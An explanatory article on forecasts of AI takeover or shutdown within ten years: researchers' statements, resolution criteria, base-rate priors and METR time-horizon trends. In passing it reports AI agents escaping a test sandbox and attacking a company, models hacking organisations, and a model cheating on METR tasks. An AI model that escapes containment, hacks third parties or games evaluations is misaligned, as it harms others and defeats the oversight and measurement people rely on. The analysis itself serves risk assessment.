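# Forecasts that AI will take over or be shut down within ten years: how they are made and how reliable they are

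## What people mean when they say AI has ten years, or that we do

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think there is a serious chance that AI systems will take control from humans, or kill them, within about ten years. Other people expect governments, the developers themselves or a shortage of money to halt advanced AI in that time. Neither event has ever happened, so nobody can forecast it just by counting past cases. Forecasters also use the same few terms ("could", "doom", "within a decade") to mean different things.

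The first of these claims reached its largest audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), also quoted his remark that executives soften their phrasing for the press and express fear in private. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Coxon expected it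 soon, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted his description of systems "that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, answered him publicly. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. NDTV also reported, as several outlets did not, that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added in a personal capacity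 that extinction or something similarly bad could come "in the next few years", and that more senior employees were more concerned.

The two main statements differ. Coxon reported what other people believe, used the word "could" and gave no probability. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not call the safety work fake. Hubinger gave a probability, but it was his own and not a company forecast, and The Next Web rightly added that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. His figure is also a minimum ("more than"), and his decade runs to September 2036.

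The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) soon blurred this distinction by combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, and put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90%. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year and roughly 4% over the first four years (1 − 0.9^0.4). Hubinger would be unlikely to spread it evenly, since the danger he described comes from systems that do not exist yet, and his words imply no particular figure for 2030.

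### The reaction

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same risk, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. American opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and a belief can spread in a cascade, in which people find it more plausible merely because they keep hearing it. Cascades spread true warnings as readily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against Coxon's view.

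Journalists' main complaint about Coxon was that he had offered no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots, or one concrete case of leaders disregarding a warning sign. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that Coxon had disclosed nothing that was not already public. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. The complaint is a fair response to the charge that two companies are behaving irresponsibly, but a much weaker one to the forecast, because no internal email could show that a system nobody has built will kill people in 2031. The evidence for or against the forecast is how fast AI improves and how well its developers can control it,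 and much of that is public. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which seems half right, since nobody can validate them in advance but readers can appraise the steps of the argument.

Forlini's other objection was that the post gave readers nothing to do. Coxon named no project to close and no law to pass, and addressed his main appeal to fellow researchers. This is a weakness in a public campaign, but it has no bearing on the probability.

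The suspicion of a commercial motive is harder to dismiss. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, at a value that might reach $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or what Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), called "fear marketing". Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and critics suspect the leading companies of inviting regulation that would favor them as incumbents. Coxon told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared the race would force it to. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so the defense about shares does not apply to him. The marketing theory is still less plausible in his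 case because similar numbers had circulated for years among people with quite different interests, including Hinton and Elon Musk, a longtime critic of Anthropic, and machine-learning researchers gave answers of 5% to 10% in a 2022 survey.

### What AI can do in December 2026

So many people listened because of what AI can now do. The strongest models work as agents that, given a goal, write and run programs, use other software and correct their own mistakes. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had long failed to solve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, noted that OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models the day Coxon resigned. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in the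 summer of 2026, announced immediately afterwards that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed and feared that AI could kill everyone. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research itself, and some have done serious things that nobody asked them to do. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, while Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations.

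This is still well short of an ability to take over. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from Axios, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that the systems of its time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to switch them off. Hubinger's "low" rating for present models, in September, is consistent with that judgment. The dispute is over what later systems will be able to do, and how soon.

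### Two other warnings

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, gave a ten-year warning a year before Coxon. He thought major risks from AI models could begin to appear in five to ten years, and advised people to prepare in case they came sooner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported this under a stronger headline that ended "within 10 years". Bengio gave no probability of extinction. He said even a 1% chance would be unacceptable, but that is a view about how much risk to tolerate, and a person could hold it while thinking the true figure was 0.5% or 60%.

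His public statements since then have been both hopeful and alarmed. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. By September he was saying that humanity was "losing control" of the technology (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026), and in November he warned of "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). These remarks are compatible, since researchers may have a solution that companies are not using. But he attached no number to any of them, so we can't tell whether his estimate changed or by how much.

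Geoffrey Irving gave a probability but no date. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a non-profit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He said the figure was not precise and reflected his view that several basic disputes about AI safety will stay open until it is too late to change course. The "two to 10" years mentioned in the essay are the period in which human actions will settle the outcome, and the deaths might come later. In a podcast interview that he recorded in June with Tom Reed, Irving expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years but allowed that it might take 10 to 20. A reader could work out a ten-year risk by combining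 the interview with the essay, but Irving has not stated one.

People can even be sure of the danger without having a view on the date. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, but they concede in the If Anyone Builds It piece *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that "nobody knows right now" when it will arrive.

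### The claim that AI will be stopped

The opposite forecast is that AI has ten years, because somebody will stop it before it can take over. A shutdown is a halt to the development or use of advanced AI, whether by law, by the developers' own decision or through a loss of funding. This forecast also gained some support in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow development deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training that year.

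Most of what people say about stopping AI, however, is advocacy, which is poor evidence of what will happen. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a guest commentary that argues for prohibiting superintelligence, but this doesn't show that a prohibition is likely. Irving wants a slowdown now, and he thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough for one. But he told Reed that "none of the lab CEOs want to hear" the argument for a company slowing down by itself.

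The most ordinary outcome for 2036 may be neither takeover nor shutdown, with AI still advancing and humans still in charge. A lasting shutdown would lower the chance of takeover, and a bad enough scare would raise the chance of a shutdown. Forecasters who give a probability of takeover should therefore say whether it already allows for people intervening. Hubinger did not specify this in his post. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, was more careful. He expected permanent loss of control *if* developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

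### The vocabulary of dated forecasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI well beyond that level. People use these terms loosely. *"AI could kill us by decade-end"* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, defined superintelligence only as the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence, which some people would already call AGI. Two forecasters who seem to be years apart may therefore differ only in their definitions.

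An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Extinction is one form it might take. People in the field often compress all this into "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of catastrophe. Some of them mean extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that people survive. Hinton, whose own guess is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The statements people set side by side in September and October 2026 were not even guesses about the same thing:

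| Who | What would happen | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on the beliefs of AI developers | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Over 10% |
| Bengio (2025) | Major risks begin to appear | Five to ten years, perhaps sooner | No figure |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | About 50% |
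| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control | No date | Expected, if superintelligence comes without better alignment |

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, and a good one spreads probability over many years. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2034 and 80% by 2050. Her median date is 2034, because she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Arrival in 2030 or 2045 should not greatly surprise her, so her median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2034. An event has no median date if the forecaster thinks it will probably never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will ever take over can therefore have a median date for AGI but none for takeover, and news reports that present the AGI date as a "date for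 doom" have invented a takeover date.

The phrase "within ten years" needs the same care. Saying that takeover *could* happen within ten years means only that its probability is above zero, or above whatever level the speaker thinks worth mentioning. Saying that it is *10% likely* means that the speaker sees a 90% chance that it will not happen by then. Saying that it is *expected* ordinarily means that it will more likely than not have happened by then. Coxon made the first kind of statement about other people's beliefs, Hubinger's figure is at least the second, and neither made the third.

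A 10% chance is still enormous when the outcome is everyone's death. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept such odds from an aircraft or a drug. Gowers, who says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular figure, calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by even 0.1% would save, in expectation, over eight million lives.

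## Stating the claim so that it can be checked, and finding a base rate

The claim "AI will take over" and the rival claim "AI will be terminated" can't be checked as written, because neither has a defined event, a deadline or a judge. The event is what has to happen for the forecast to come true. The deadline should be a particular day, since "by 2036" could mean 1 January or 31 December. The judge is a person, panel or published statistic used to decide whether the event has happened if people disagree. Forecasters call the written version of these three requirements the resolution criteria. The event is the hardest to define, because both claims combine outcomes that could happen separately.

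### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

An AI takeover might be temporary, with people losing control of their governments and recovering it a few months later. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose control and can never get it back. It could happen without any seizure of power, if people handed one decision after another to AI until they could no longer reverse course. Extinction might follow a takeover, but it might also happen because a few people used an obedient AI to design a plague, without AI ever controlling anything. A forecaster can consistently give extinction from AI a 10% chance and takeover 5%, but only if she thinks at least half of the extinction risk comes from something other than takeover.

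In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people for the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), and half were worried about AI. The definition covered extinction and also an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion, or its population below one million, for at least a million years. These thresholds are exact, but no judge could confirm a collapse until the million years had passed. The definition also excludes some obvious takeovers, such as one in which AI systems seize every government but keep the factories running and leave 50 million people alive under their control.

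The same people also estimated when, if ever, AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. This definition is too broad to be used for takeover, because it would include a world where people had gladly left the big decisions to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that not every participant would have considered displacement bad.

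Conditional questions also need careful reading. In its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the forecasting website Metaculus asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. Its users' combined answer of 45% is an opinion about how severe such a catastrophe would be and doesn't measure how likely one is.

### Five meanings of shutdown

Someone who predicts that AI will be shut down could have any of these in mind:

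| Meaning | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One product retired | A company drops an old model, usually for a newer one | Everything else, including that company's newer models |
| One model withdrawn by order | A government or court takes a particular model off the market | Other models, and the training of successors |
| A company's pause | One developer stops training or releasing models for a time | Its competitors |
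| An international ban | Several states outlaw AI development above some level | Perhaps existing systems, and any secret projects |
| A collapse of funding | Investors stop paying for larger models and data centres | Use of existing models, and research on small budgets |

Companies retire products all the time, so a forecast that they will do so is nearly certain to come true, and we learn nothing from it about the future of advanced AI. The steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026 to pause some training belong in the third row. Only a ban or a collapse of funding could stop the whole field, and a collapse is the only event in the table that nobody has to decide on. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI research will go through another dormant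 period, or "AI winter". They list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and government intervention as possible causes. Several of these could also lead to a ban, so the last two rows are not independent.

Mixing up the rows can reverse the meaning of a forecast. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a thinly traded prediction-market question, includes the event that "an AI system" is shut down before 2050 for seeking power. An engineer switching off one misbehaving test model would count. Traders put the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 at 45% if such a shutdown happens and 13% if it does not. They presumably took a shutdown as a sign that AI had become dangerous, whereas a lasting international ban ought to make that outcome less likely.

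### Good and bad criteria

"AI takes over the world by 2036" is a bad question for obvious reasons, but criteria can also be precise and miss the point. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* has a criterion under which AI systems legally restrict the access of more than 5% of a country's citizens to some type or area of housing or employment for at least a year. A government could meet it by running its professional licensing through software, with ministers in full control throughout. One commenter objected that most people would picture AI taking over a national government, for example by manipulation or blackmail. A better question about takeover might read:

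> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will AI systems hold effective control of the governments or armed forces of countries with at least half the world's people for 90 days in a row, after the human authorities there have tried and failed to remove them? Five judges, chosen jointly in advance by sceptics and believers, will decide by majority vote before 30 June 2037.

This would still miss a hidden takeover, or one in which people had been persuaded not to resist. It also would not show that a takeover was permanent, because by 2037 the judges could say only that attempts to regain control had failed so far. If everyone were dead, there would be no one to judge the claim.

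*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" that would use its own judgment to decide questions no other source could settle. Forecasts of AI takeover seem to need a panel like this, because no official statistic would show whether a takeover had happened. However, forecasters then have to predict the council's opinions as well as the event.

On the other side, "Will AI be shut down by 2036?" is bad because a retired chatbot would be enough for one reader, while another would hold out for as long as a single laboratory anywhere stayed open. A better question picks one row of the table:

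> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will there be twelve months in a row when laws in force in both the United States and China forbid anyone to train an AI model with more computing power than was used for the largest model trained before those laws? The same panel decides, from published laws and public reports of enforcement. Withdrawn products, company pauses and falls in investment do not count.

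A funding collapse needs its own question, such as whether the five companies that spend most on AI data centres will cut their combined yearly spending by three quarters from its peak and keep it that low for two years. Forecasters can check the answer in the companies' accounts. Limits on computing power are harder to verify. Sarma and colleagues warn that these limits are a crude proxy for what a system can do, that developers can design around them, and that the relevant figures are often secret.

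Precision also changes the forecast. In surveys, wording alone has shifted median dates by decades. According to Sarma and colleagues, criteria for the arrival of AGI usually describe something narrower and easier to achieve than AGI itself, which probably makes dates on forecasting websites too early. The takeover question above probably has the opposite effect, because some real takeovers would fall short of control over half the world's population.

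### Turning a ten-year probability into a yearly one

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly risks. Suppose the risk is the same number, r, in every year. The chance of getting through ten years is then (1 − r)^10, and this must equal 1 − P, where P is the ten-year probability. So

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10).

Hubinger's 10% comes to about 1.05% a year, and a 35% chance over ten years comes to about 4.2% a year. Dividing by ten would give 1% and 3.5%, which are too low because each year's risk applies only if the event has not already happened. The error grows with the ten-year probability.

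A constant yearly risk is a poor description of AI, whose abilities change every few months, though it is reasonable for house fires, since next year's houses will be much like this year's. If the yearly risk of an AI takeover instead doubled every year and still added up to 10% over the decade, it would start at about 0.01% and reach about 5% in the tenth year. The total risk over the first four years would be about 0.15%, compared with 4% at a constant rate. The risk could also rise and then fall, if developers built a very capable system and learned to control it. One serious accident might suddenly raise the yearly chance of a ban tenfold.

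Converting a forecast for 2100 into a ten-year forecast by spreading the risk evenly can be misleading. The worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project gave a final median forecast of 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is 0.29% a year, or less than 3% in any decade. But the same group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, so its members can hardly have thought the risk was the same in the 2030s as in the 2090s.

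### Laplace's rule of succession

A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If something has never happened, its base rate is zero, but zero is the wrong forecast because new things do happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this problem. He assumed that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening on each trial, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before any trials are observed. If each day is a trial, and an observer knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, the chance of a sunrise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the frequency the observer would get by adding two extra days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

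The same reasoning works for failures. Historians of AI usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since. The chance of failure is therefore 71/72 in the next year, 72/73 in the year after that, and so on up to 80/81. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 71/81, because the other terms cancel. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or 12%.

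The number 70 is the only thing in this calculation that is specific to AI. Since 1956, AI has also not taken over, and no international ban has stopped it, so the rule gives takeover and a ban 12% each as well. These estimates can't all be sensible, because a takeover of the whole world would presumably require something like AGI first. Takeover could be as likely as AGI only if AGI always led to it at once.

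Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, tested the rule by applying it from the start of AI research in 1956. It would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The result also depends on the length of each trial. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

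### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but changed its inputs. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at particular evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they draw on a little general knowledge about technology, but nothing about how AI systems work or what they can do. He imagined a person isolated since 1956 who has been told only how much effort went into AI research each year and that AGI has not arrived. By AGI he meant programs that perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a stricter definition than the one used here.

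The forecaster has to make four choices: when to start counting, what to count as a trial, how likely success was on the first trial, and how strongly to react to failures. Davidson expresses the last choice as a number of "virtual successes", which is 1 in Laplace's rule and in most of his own calculations. With that value and a first-year chance of 1/N, the chance after n failed years is 1/(N + n) for the next year and 10/(N + n + 9) for the next ten. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred an N of about 300, which means a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years. After 70 failures, the chance is 1/370 for the next year and 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten.

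Seventy years of failure reduce Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72, but Davidson's only from 1/300 to 1/370. The 2.6% is low mostly because Davidson's starting chance for 1956 was already low. So the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have long tried and failed is weak.

Davidson's own forecasts also ran to 2036, but they started at the end of 2020, when the same two calculations gave 20% and 4%. The results are now 12% and 2.6% only because six of the sixteen years have passed.

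A calendar year is an odd unit for measuring research, since far more people work on AI now than in 1970. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He assumed that research effort normally grows 4.3% a year, the American average since 1930, and that AI research effort grows about 11% a year. Because faster growth means more trials per year, his central estimate for 2036 doubled from 4% to 8%. Applying the same steps to the ten years from 2026 gives about 5%, also roughly double the calendar-year estimate.

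Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as a trial. Computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers, by fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010 according to Sarma and colleagues. On this count, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the most expensive training run that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. He settled on 15% after giving weight to versions that start the count only when computers became powerful enough to rival a brain. Starting later raises the forecast because it leaves out most of the failed trials.

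He combined all three ways of counting, with an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated in advance that the 8% should drop to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did.

### How far to trust the answer

The first-year chance matters more than any other input, and it depends on what one thinks AGI resembles. Davidson considered four comparison classes. The last column of the table below applies his formula to the ten years from the end of 2026, counting by calendar years.

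| Comparison class | First-year chance | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build: optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 7.8% |
| The same: conservative reading | 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| The same: lowest defensible figure | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 5.6% |
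| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 4.0% |

Davidson thought the first class was the most relevant, but estimates from that class alone differ by a factor of more than twenty. He based the class partly on eleven successful projects that took a median of 75 years, and he acknowledged that a list of successes leaves out the failures. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He called all the arguments from these classes fairly weak.

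For takeover, the possible comparisons differ more sharply. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics in their project started from the world's usual slow pace of change, which makes a sudden end to humanity improbable. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, which suggests a grim outlook once AI is much more capable than people. Both comparisons have weaknesses. People design and test AI systems, whereas large mammals did not design or test humans, and the slow-changing past contained no machines that could do scientific research. Neither group had a base rate in the ordinary sense, since each was reasoning from an analogy it found natural. The sceptics' final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

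A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's report, called the method "useless" because there is no clear first attempt at AGI whose probability of success one could sensibly state. It is hard to believe that anyone could have built AGI with the computers of 1956. Davidson agreed that a constant chance is unrealistic and tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in turn. These models gave a tiny chance of success at first, but after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two. This is only partly reassuring, because he fixed the chance of success in the first hundred years in advance and assumed nothing about how many steps were left.

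Some readers thought Davidson had departed too far from Laplace's rule, which gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. In the online discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one was still tempted by the plain rule, and Davidson conceded that the optimism of AI's founders in 1956 was some reason for a higher first-year chance. But he had a good argument against 50%. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace. The rule makes early success so likely that decades of failure would have raised the probability that AGI is impossible to 92% by 2020, leaving only a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, that probability would have risen only to 29%, leaving a higher chance of AGI by 2036, 6.3%.

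The most serious weakness of Davidson's model is that its isolated observer has never heard that AI systems write software or prove theorems. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, rated the model the best of those it reviewed that rely on broad historical comparisons. The model's median date for AGI or similarly transformative AI was later than 2100, whereas the one Epoch preferred among models based on computing power and technical progress gave 2052. Davidson thought in 2021 that leaving out this evidence of AI progress made his near-term figures too high, because AI at the time was so far from AGI, but in December 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low.

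Davidson's defence is that he was offering a starting point, which people should adjust for whatever else they know. Several weak comparisons together can still rule out extreme starting points, and anyone who dismisses AGI because it has never happened has also chosen a comparison class, without saying which. This seems right, and is a fair answer to people who treat "unprecedented" as meaning "almost impossible". But he also wrote that his method is of little use when people can measure how fast they are approaching a goal, and they now have several such measurements for AI.

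## Extrapolating trends in what AI can do

The best known of these measurements is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, whereas an ordinary benchmark, or standard test, is scored out of 100 and becomes useless once models get nearly everything right. Time horizons also allow models from 2019 and 2026 to be compared on the same chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople share the chart constantly, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

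### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can mark automatically. The shortest take people seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program to convert it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. METR, which ran the study, paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and timed them. It collected more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without human times, it used the researchers' estimates.

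Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% horizon. The last step was to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line, and fit a line to them.

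The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for its o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

People often misread these figures. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The even chance of success applies to two-hour tasks as a group, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of newcomers. When METR tested people on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than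 the staff who maintained it, so a "16-hour" task might take an insider one to three hours.

The slope of the line is more reliable than any single point on it. If METR chose tasks that AI finds easy, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time would hardly change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), tests this by allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The slope could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times recorded for those tasks would be too short, and so would the horizons of recent models.

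### The acceleration, and the shortage of long tasks

Progress has sped up since 2023. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

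The same analysis predicted that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027, because companies would no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning so quickly. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could expand it very fast while it used only a small part of the training budget, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Epoch AI also found that the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

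Some of the speed-up in 2024 may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This effect can't explain the growth since 2025, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by then.

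METR is now running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra had forecast only 24 hours for the end of the year and already thought this much too low. The 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks are long enough to make the model fail. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and since May METR has warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

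In June METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR said it considered none of these a robust measurement.

METR responded by building longer and less tidy tasks. It published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not find one of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at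 scoring philosophical arguments.

### How long until a working month?

Kwa and colleagues chose a month of human work, or 167 hours, as the horizon to forecast. A new employee typically starts to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does. The calculation is simple:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present horizon)

The horizon must double about 3.4 times (log2(10.4)) to grow from 16 hours to 167. That takes 24 months if it doubles every seven months and 14 months if it doubles every four.

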